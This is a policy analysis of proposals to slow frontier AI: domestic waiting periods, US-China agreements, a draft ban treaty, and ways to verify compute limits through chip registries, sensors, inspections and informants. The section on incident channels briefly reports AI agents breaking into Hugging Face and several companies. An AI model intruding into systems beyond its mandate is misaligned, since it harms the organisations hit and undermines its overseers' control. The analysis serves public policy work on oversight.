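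Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay does not name a bill, sponsor or committee for the waiting period. Measures with support in both parties are more likely to become law first. Wiblin lists whistleblower protection, incident reporting to Congress, and a requirement that labs secure their models against Chinese theft before training stronger ones. The security requirement would be a pacing rule in practice, because a lab with poor security would have to stop training stronger models. It might also win votes from people who oppose slowing down for any other reason.

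### Whom would the rules favour?

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry shapes the rules, or the body that enforces them, to its own advantage. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of it, saying that the company used fear to promote rules that hurt start-ups. The charge now takes two opposing forms.

In the first form, the rules are too strict for everyone except the companies that proposed them, because smaller challengers are less able to afford compliance. Hot Air adds that few people outside the labs have the expertise to audit them, and that many of those few have social or financial ties to Anthropic. It also quotes a critic of draft legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The draft set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, about 1 per cent of what the largest models now use and a tenth of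 the threshold in the California and New York laws.

That threshold does look too low, but it need not cover small companies. Under the framework Anthropic published in June, a developer also had to have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up that met only the compute threshold would be exempt. The government could address the ties between auditors and labs by employing evaluators itself or assigning them to companies.

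The second form, that the labs want rules too weak to constrain them, has better evidence. Politico reported in October on a bill that Anthropic had drafted and promoted in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model under this bill, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In an essay six weeks later, Amodei asked for nearly the reverse on both points.

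Anthropic may have changed its mind, and one of its policy staff said soon after the leak that the company would revise the part about state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, calls the November essay very good but expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong laws, noting that the October draft is the only federal bill it has supported. Amodei has promised to make passing his principles into law one of his top priorities. Whether Anthropic lobbies for a bill that contains them will be much better evidence of its position than either essay.

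Open models raise a problem that none of these thresholds solves. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no agency can withdraw them, so a careful regulator would have to be stricter with an open model than with one it could later shut down. The waiting period would also be hard to apply, since other developers could immediately download the model and use it in their own research. If the rules discouraged American companies from publishing strong models, many users would probably turn to Chinese ones, which Hot Air says can cost as little as one-thirtieth of the price.

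### Weak agencies and foreign rivals

Amodei suggests giving CAISI, the government's testing centre, the power to block models, which it doesn't have today. The centre would need many more experts, and it would face companies with far more money and information. It could also be too powerful. The AI Futures Project warns that a hostile government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this fear reasonable. In June, Amodei asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

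Limits on compute are safer in this respect. They apply equally to every lab, and an official could overlook a violation only by ignoring a number that is over the limit. But the limits also slow careful and careless labs by the same amount. If Congress does not trust the agency, it would do better to start with simple limits and a fixed wait, then add the power to judge individual models as the agency gains experience.

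The objection about China is weaker against a short wait than against a long pause. If each new model doubled the speed of research, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay American labs by 30 to 45 days per generation. Even if Chinese developers moved as fast as American labs would have without the rule, a seven-month lead would last about five to seven generations. If models sped up research much more than that, the lead would run out after two to four generations. Chinese labs are unlikely to adopt the wait by themselves. In September, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions published a plan for reaching full recursive self-improvement.

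A domestic law can allow for this. The AI Futures Project suggests tightening the American limits if China adopts similar ones and relaxing them if China speeds up. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if American labs stopped completely, which would leave time to react. But a rule that loosens whenever a rival appears to speed up gives labs a reason to exaggerate what the rival is doing, so the decision to relax it should not depend on the labs' estimates. Amodei also supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips.

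## What have the United States and China agreed, and what more could they agree?

American law cannot make a Chinese lab slow down, so slowing AI development in both countries requires an agreement between their governments. So far the two governments have agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but none of these agreements limits how fast anyone develops AI.

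### What is in writing

The table lists each understanding and where it appears. None of them is a treaty.

| Date | Understanding | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| May 2026 | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI | A Chinese foreign ministry statement; American officials' remarks |
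| September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Both governments' written accounts, in different words |
| 10 November 2026 | The two sides expect to exchange methods of testing models | A speech by Treasury Secretary Bessent |
| 19 November 2026 | Closer cooperation on AI | The Chinese written account |
| 19 November 2026 | Humans must take part in military decisions | An interview with Bessent the next day |

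President Joe Biden and Xi reached the 2024 understanding in Lima, Peru. It is the firmest of the six because both governments published the same commitment. But it covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the systems that detect an attack or advise a leader how to respond. A president with ten minutes to act on a warning from one of these systems therefore has less control than the statement implies.

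Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). Bessent said that month that he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead. He expected to build in American practices and values and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, later described the relationship as one in which "neither side stands above the other" (Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). Americans who see the dialogue as a way to spread their own standards may therefore find that China expects to help write whatever standards are adopted.

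On 20 September, just before Xi visited Washington, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The Chinese report of the meeting, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contained a single sentence about AI.

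Both governments published the results of Xi's visit a few days later. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". It says both countries agreed to use the new term. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same two items but calls them an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". It does not mention an agreement about terms.

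This difference in wording could matter in practice. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general, but many researchers use it only for systems far beyond human ability, which do not exist yet. If a less capable model broke into a foreign network, one side could claim that the channel did not cover it. Neither text defines an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

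Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to share American AI with China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he puts the American lead at a year or more, well above Epoch AI's average of seven months. If he believes the lead is that large, he has less reason to bargain.

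Bessent's speech on 10 November went a little further than the September texts. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release" and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Bessent was describing what the US government hoped to discuss, so his speech is weak evidence of what China has accepted.

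Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Chinese account promises more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but announces no new rule. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
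- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the last might cover only the order that starts a campaign. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding, so no text settles which version is right. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They could have added a sentence on AI to that declaration if all three had agreed on one.

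Trump's own account is broader and vaguer. He said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, according to Frudd. But in Shenzhen he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports. The two remarks are compatible if he means similar national rules rather than a treaty. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could put the military understanding in writing.

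### What China wants

In September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. China's leaders acknowledge that AI is dangerous, but they talk about developing it safely rather than more slowly. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said both countries had the "capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and to keep it under human control, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*.

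China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for testing, human control and an equal right for every country to develop AI. It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to coordinate rules and help poorer countries use AI. Neither proposal would limit the pace of development. Both suit a country that is behind, because a rule against withholding technology mainly constrains the country with the most advanced technology.

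They are more than a bargaining position, however, because China already makes developers register and test their models. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world. The early rules dealt mainly with controlling information, but newer ones cover companion chatbots and AI agents. Beijing could use this system to hold back a dangerous model, which CAISI, the American testing centre, has no power to do.

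China's main complaint is about export controls. The United States tightened them on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department helped write the new rule. China is therefore discussing AI safety with an official who is also restricting its access to chips.

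In September Xi said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and not guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Wang Yi defined "fairness" as, among other things, not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". By that standard, an American offer to slow down together while keeping the chip controls is unfair, because it would leave China permanently behind. This objection is reasonable, and any agreement on pace would have to address it. But it is not a reason for China to refuse an agreement that would not affect the gap between the two countries, such as a promise to report incidents.

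### From incident warnings to a ban

The possible agreements below run roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Agreement | What both gain | What the United States gives up | What China gives up | What they must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | Secrecy about its labs' failures | Secrecy about its labs' failures | Whether either side withheld a warning |
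| Shared testing practice | Safer models in the other country | Part of its lead in testing methods | Some secrecy about its models and regulators | Very little |
| Limits on military uses | Less risk of accidental escalation | Speed in combat | Speed in combat | Whether a person really decides |
| Limits on automated AI research | Time to study each new model | A chance to extend its lead | A chance to catch up suddenly | What models do inside labs |
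| Limits on training | Slower growth in dangerous abilities | Some use of its larger supply of chips | Some growth in its own largest models | Chips, data centres and training runs |
| A ban on superintelligence | Protection from loss of control and from a rival's decisive advantage | The prize it expects to win | Its hope of winning that prize | All of these, plus smaller computers and research |

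An incident channel helps most when a victim cannot tell an accident from an attack. Suppose the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead. Chinese officials would have had to judge quickly whether the American government was responsible, and a prompt warning could have stopped them from retaliating. But a government can only pass on what its labs tell it. Google took about four months to disclose that Gemini had broken into three companies, so the channel needs domestic rules that make labs report incidents quickly. Both governments also need to show some restraint in assigning blame, because if American officials treat a Chinese warning as proof that Chinese models are dangerous, China has less reason to send the next one.

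Sharing tests raises a different problem, because a method for finding a dangerous ability can sometimes help a lab create it. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he thinks the United States should want even its adversaries to use it. If the details of a test are too sensitive to share, officials could compare their general approaches to testing. Each country could learn from the other, since the United States has more experience of testing frontier models and China has more of running a compulsory system.

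Limits on military uses would reduce the danger of a war that neither side intended. They are hard to agree on because armies want AI partly for its speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He thinks that without clear rules about which decisions are left to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. An inspector could confirm that a system requires an officer's approval, but not that the officer would have time to consider the decision.

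The two governments could first extend what they have already put in writing to the warning and advisory systems around nuclear weapons. Trump called in September for arms control talks between the United States, Russia and China, according to Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026). Such talks could include those systems.

Declarations on military AI involving more countries have achieved less. More than 50 countries have endorsed a non-binding declaration that the United States launched in 2023, but China has not. Both countries signed a brief call for responsible use of military AI at a summit in The Hague that year, but they declined to join 35 others in endorsing a declaration in Spain in February 2026.

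### Agreements that would slow development

None of the agreements so far would slow an AI lab much. A limit on automated AI research would slow labs more, and China may have more reason to want one than its public position suggests. China has less compute for experiments, so it would probably gain less from automated research than the United States, and recursive self-improvement could give the United States a permanent lead. A shared limit would protect China from that outcome and would also protect the United States from China copying enough coding ability to catch up suddenly.

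Amodei's waiting period would be one such limit. If only the United States waits, its lead can shrink with each new model, which need not happen if both countries wait. But an inspector can't detect a breach from outside a lab, because using a new model for research looks much the same as using it to serve customers. Each country would need access to records inside the other's labs, or a technical substitute for that access.

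Limits on training are easier to observe, since large training runs need large data centres, but it is hard to decide what counts as an equal sacrifice. Suppose the United States has 160 units of compute and China has 10, in line with the Institute for Progress's estimate of a sixteen-fold American advantage.

- If both halve what they have, they are left with 80 and 5. The ratio is still 16, so the American lead from compute stays at about 13 months.
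- If both accept a ceiling of 10 units, the United States gives up 150 units and China gives up nothing. The lead from compute disappears.

American negotiators would prefer the percentage cut and Chinese negotiators the ceiling. An intermediate ceiling of, say, 40 units would cut the American advantage to four-fold and the lead from compute to about 6.5 months, while leaving China room to grow. China would then have something to gain from the agreement. The United States would still be ahead at the start, but not forever, because China could grow to the same ceiling.

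The United States could also compensate China for accepting a limit that preserves the American lead. It could share older discoveries, as the leader does in Stafford and Trager's model, or supply chips for monitored civilian use. American officials would probably see this as helping a rival, but China has little reason to accept such a limit without some compensation.

### Three ways to proceed

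Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for *AI safety in parallel*. Each country would reduce the dangers of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does. The two would share warnings and testing methods, and treat binding agreements as a bonus. He doubts that they could now reach a binding agreement with real force, and thinks it matters more that both learn to build AI safely than that they make the same promises.

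His plan does not depend on trust. American officials cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger seriously, but a long technical conversation usually shows whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. This gives each government some evidence of what the other might do, and stops it from assuming the worst. In a stag hunt, such evidence could be enough to prevent a needless race.

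Parallel safety would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma. A self-interested government will adopt safety measures that protect it and require little sacrifice, but it will not give up several months of progress while a rival continues. Parallel safety could therefore make each model less dangerous without slowing the development of the next. Sheehan accepts that his approach may prove insufficient and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. This is a weakness if the next few years are decisive, because negotiating a treaty and building the means to verify it both take time.

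Sheehan also opposes trading American chips for Chinese safety measures. He argues that safety needs sustained effort, and that a government that sees it as a concession will do it badly. He is right about testing and research, where an inspector cannot tell whether the effort is sincere. His argument is less convincing for a limit on training, because a country can obey a cap on compute without believing in it. Governments could therefore keep bargaining out of the technical dialogue and still negotiate over chips in separate talks.

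Amodei's September essay sets out a three-step plan that ends with global cooperation. Until then, the United States would keep its chip controls and its lead. A practical advantage of this order is that American labs would have tried embedded evaluators and joint limits before the two governments negotiated over pace, and could show China how these worked.

However, keeping the controls until then may make the last step harder. Chinese commentators already see the proposal as containment, and a growing American lead would support that view. If AI competition follows Stafford and Trager's model, a large enough lead would also remove Washington's reason to offer a deal. In that case, the United States should open talks about the pace of AI development while China is still close enough behind to worry Washington.

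The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants a treaty that stops the most advanced AI development. It expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Its researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would keep existing AI services running but ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could train models with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The cap on further training of existing models would be lower.

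The limit is strict. It is a tenth of the level at which the EU's toughest duties for general-purpose models begin, and about a thousandth of what the largest models now use. Anyone with computing equipment equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to place it under monitoring. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 16 of them ran at 40 per cent of that speed, they would need

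10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 156 million seconds,

or about five years, to reach the prohibited level. A cheat would therefore have to hide many more chips than that, which is what the monitoring is meant to catch.

A fixed compute limit would gradually weaken as methods improved. If researchers found ways to get the same ability from a third as much compute each year, then after two years a lab could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what would take 9 × 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance with the treaty harder to check. This ban is the draft's most troubling part, because enforcing it would require inspectors to watch what scientists study and publish, not just count chips, and much useful work on ordinary AI could fall under it.

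MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. But their draft addresses one Chinese objection better than Amodei's plan does, because it would stop the leading country as well as the one behind. Whether the treaty is worth its drawbacks depends mainly on how likely loss of control is. For someone who shares MIRI's estimate, incident channels and shared tests leave most of the danger in place. But someone who puts the risk at about 1 per cent would see the treaty as giving up enormous benefits, and imposing intrusive policing, to prevent something that will probably never happen.

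Other countries could also take part, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a global pact on AI. A wide agreement would make it harder for a lab to escape the rules by moving abroad, but it would achieve little unless both the United States and China joined. Stan reports that the Trump administration has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. For now, then, an agreement between the two governments has a better chance than a global one.

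## How could a country check that its rival has slowed down?

A government that slowed its own labs under an agreement would want evidence that its rival was doing the same. *Verification* means the methods one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement. Governments can already find most very large data centres, but they can't yet reliably tell what a foreign data centre is computing. An agreement signed today would therefore depend heavily on inspectors and informants.

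### What would inspectors need to see?

An agreement to slow down could limit chips, data centres, training runs, the use of AI in research, or the models that labs use and sell. Chips and data centres are the easiest to observe. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and running thousands of these chips together requires a large building, a lot of electricity and heavy cooling equipment. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives this as a reason to monitor compute rather than data or algorithms.

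A training run is hard to detect because the same chips can run models for customers. Automated research is even harder to detect, since it differs from customer use only in the content of the work. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but a lab that breaks an agreement can keep its best model to itself.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that the work a country declares follows the rules and that it is doing no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres, and no single method does both well.

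| Method | What it can detect | What it may expose | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from their declared place | Who owns how much compute | In part |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Location and size of sites | Yes |
| On-site inspection | False declarations about a site | Layout, security, perhaps models | Yes, if the host agrees |
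| Sensors and network taps | Undeclared training | When chips are busy; with taps, the data they exchange | Early tests only |
| Limits built into chips | Work above a permitted amount | How much each chip is used | No |
| Re-running declared work | False claims about that work | Code, data and models, unless a trusted computer protects them | Not at the necessary scale |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any breach that staff know about | Anything that staff know | Yes |

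### Counting the chips

A registry would track each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre, and inspectors would compare the records with what they found there. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says this is feasible for new chips because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors and only three firms make the fast memory they need.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. They think investigators could trace many of the rest but would still miss about a million. A million chips would be enough for ten hidden clusters of 100,000.

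Smuggling can create gaps between the number of chips on record and the number in data centres. Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI suggests that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. Regular counts would reveal a gap like this, but not where the chips had gone. A shared registry would also require China to declare its smuggled chips, which it is unlikely to do unless the United States promises not to punish the buyers.

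The United States is building part of a registry to enforce its export controls. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that confirms which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5 per cent of Epoch AI's total. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track their advanced products. Congressional leaders have approved adding it to the annual defence bill, which has not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

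The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) ("Nvidia privately told a congressman that it can track"). The bill would accept inspections, sworn statements or a signal that each chip sends when it connects. The signal is the hardest to evade, but a smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

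Washington could use this system to see where American chips are, but Beijing could not use it to find out how many chips American labs have, and it would not cover chips made in China. A registry could support an agreement between the two countries only if both opened their factories and sales records.

### Watching from outside

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) separates methods that need the permission of the country being observed from those that don't. Satellites are the main example of the second kind. A site with 10,000 H100-type chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, which look out of place on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

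Smaller data centres are harder to tell apart from other buildings. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are no more useful at this scale, and even a steady load of 10 megawatts could belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. Satellite images also don't show who is using a data centre or how much, as Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

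These results are for sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, though they think the larger site would be hard to hide.

### How long would a hidden training run take?

Suppose a government secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, about a tenth of what the largest models now use. It has 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run takes

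10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips it takes about 29 days. A government that wants to cheat therefore has to choose between a site that is easier to hide and one that finishes sooner.

Suppose inspectors checked once a month, and each check had a 20 per cent chance of finding the site. They would make at least nine checks during the 290-day run, and nine checks would have about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁹) of finding it. They would make at most one check during the 29-day run, so they would miss it at least 80 per cent of the time. In practice, each check would be more likely to find the larger site needed for the shorter run, but monthly checks would still leave little time to stop that run.

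The time available also depends on where the agreement sets its limit. The table uses the same speed per chip.

| Operations in the run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would ban only training runs above 10²⁷ operations. To break that limit within a year, a government would need a site so large that satellites would have a good chance of finding it. MIRI's draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁴, which a site with 1,000 chips could reach in a month. Strict limits are therefore much harder to verify than lenient ones, although they leave a wider margin before a model becomes dangerous.

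### Sending inspectors

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, read their serial numbers and trace the cables between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that such access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors can also confirm that machines are switched off, so a complete shutdown of a data centre is easier to check than a slowdown, during which a developer could hide prohibited work among permitted work.

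A right to inspect is useful only if governments are willing to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), no country has ever done so. Demanding an inspection implies that the other government is cheating, which is a serious accusation, so routine visits would probably be more dependable.

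### Devices that record or limit what chips do

Sensors could monitor a data centre between visits. During training, thousands of chips usually calculate together and then draw less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, whereas the power used to serve customers has no such regular cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre. Using five minutes of data at a time, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that operators did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

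At that rate, every honest site would have about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. Combining the evidence from a whole day works better. Against the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried, the meter still caught 87 per cent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small experiments, an operator using the disguise also needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get the same result, which would stretch a 29-day run to between 56 and 106 days.

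All the power readings in that work came from a simulation. The meter detects training only by its rhythm, so it could flag other workloads with a similar cycle and miss training that did not proceed in regular steps.

A test on real hardware gave better results. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing to a chip and used the readings to teach a monitor to recognise permitted work. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than a thousand false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips. The monitor can also miss training without any sign of a fault if the operator secretly trains a model while the monitor is still learning what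 permitted work looks like.

Network taps would show more, because they copy the data that chips exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring only the link between a cluster and the outside world. This would require far fewer devices than tapping the links between chips and would give evidence of how a known site uses its compute, but it would not help find a hidden site.

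Chips could also enforce a limit themselves. In one design described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), small security circuits spread across the chip hold an allowance that shrinks with each calculation, and the chip stops working when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100 chip. But nobody has built a working version. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide adoption another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

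Such a limit also gives somebody the power to shut down another country's data centres. China would be unlikely to accept chips that Washington could disable, and the United States would object to chips that Beijing could disable. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would reduce the risk of abuse, but it would also let a country's allies block action against it.

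### Re-running samples of declared work

A lab could prove what it had trained without publishing the model. It would save the model at regular stages and give inspectors a *hash* of each saved version, along with hashes of the code and data used to produce the next version. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal the contents. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes registering every saved version in this way with an independent body.

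Inspectors would then choose stages at random, and a computer that both sides trusted would repeat them. If the result didn't match the next saved version, the lab's account would be false. If 1 per cent of the stages were false, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

AI chips do not always give exactly the same answer twice, so inspectors would have to allow small differences, which a lab might exploit. Inspectors also would not find undeclared work by re-running declared work. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors add up the computation in all the declared work and compare it with the site's total, estimated from power meters and other sensors. If the declared work accounted for only 80 per cent of the total, inspectors would ask about the rest.

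### Asking the people involved

Staff may know about a breach that no sensor can detect. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews simple enough to start now, but cannot say how well these would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants in an authoritarian country would also need a safe way out, so he proposes asylum for them and their families.

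A secret project is harder to hide when more people work on it. If each of 200 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 87 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. Staff chosen by a government for their loyalty would be less likely to talk than this assumes. The greater worry is that AI systems could replace most of the researchers, leaving few people who could report anything.

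### How likely does detection have to be?

Verification can deter cheating without catching it every time. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if its rival catches it. If p is the chance of detection, it can expect (1 − p) × G − p × L from cheating. Cheating pays only if

p < G ÷ (G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 4, a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough to remove the temptation to cheat. Three independent methods that each had a 30 per cent chance of detecting cheating would together have a 66 per cent chance of detecting it. But if a government thought secret training would bring a decisive advantage, so that G was 16, the chance of detection would have to reach 80 per cent.

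The formula assumes that a government gains nothing from cheating if its rival catches it, which is true only if detection comes early. A government caught after the training run has finished still has the model. If it keeps the full gain, its expected net gain is G − p × L, so cheating is worthwhile whenever p is below G ÷ L. With G = 5 and L = 4, early detection deters cheating if its probability is above 56 per cent. Late detection doesn't deter cheating even when detection is certain, because the government still gains 1. The model might also help the government resist its rival's penalty, which would make L smaller.

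An annual inspection, however thorough, would be a poor defence against a 29-day training run. A less accurate sensor that detected the run in its first week could be more useful, if inspectors could follow up quickly.

### Progress that needs few chips

More efficient algorithms weaken a fixed compute limit and shorten hidden training runs. If a training run needed only a ninth of the compute, a site with 10,000 chips could finish it in 32 days instead of 290. Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites.

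A government could also try to hide a training run by distributing it across a hundred ordinary-looking buildings connected over the internet. This would be harder to detect with satellites than with a registry, which counts chips wherever they are. It would also require more installation staff and create more traffic between sites, giving intelligence agencies other ways to discover it.

AI research may need very few chips. Scher, who works at MIRI, cites a finding that about half the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But he argues that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier still need to run large tests, which inspectors are more likely to detect.

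Scher also lists ways to monitor the research directly. AI systems could review a lab's code, or the requests its researchers send to models, and report only possible violations. That would help enforce Amodei's waiting period, which depends on what a new model is used for. But a lab might trick the reviewing system, and inspectors would have to make sure it was given all the code and requests. Some of Scher's other options are much more intrusive, including search warrants, sting operations and software that monitors employees' computers.

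How much checking is necessary depends on the agreement's aim. A permanent ban on superintelligence could fail because of one small group with a good idea. An agreement to slow the frontier by several months can still work despite some secret research, as long as the cheating country can't turn that research into a much stronger model before its rival reacts. The rival would have less time to react if recursive self-improvement allowed a small, hidden project to advance quickly.

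### Could inspection become spying?

An inspector who can confirm what a lab is training may also learn how to copy it. The United States has more to lose from this because its labs are ahead, while China might worry that inspectors would identify targets for a later attack. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies on earlier security agreements, suggests that governments accept more intrusive monitoring when they see a greater danger. Governments that think humans are unlikely to lose control of AI will therefore probably refuse the most revealing methods.

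Monitoring can also be designed to reveal less sensitive information. A power meter outside a data center reveals very little, and the computer that re-runs declared work could report only whether the results matched. Baker and colleagues would monitor only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would exempt most companies and universities. They would also have both countries examine each network tap and sensor before use, so that the country being monitored can check that the device isn't secretly sending out its data, and the other country can check that the device hasn't been altered by the host.

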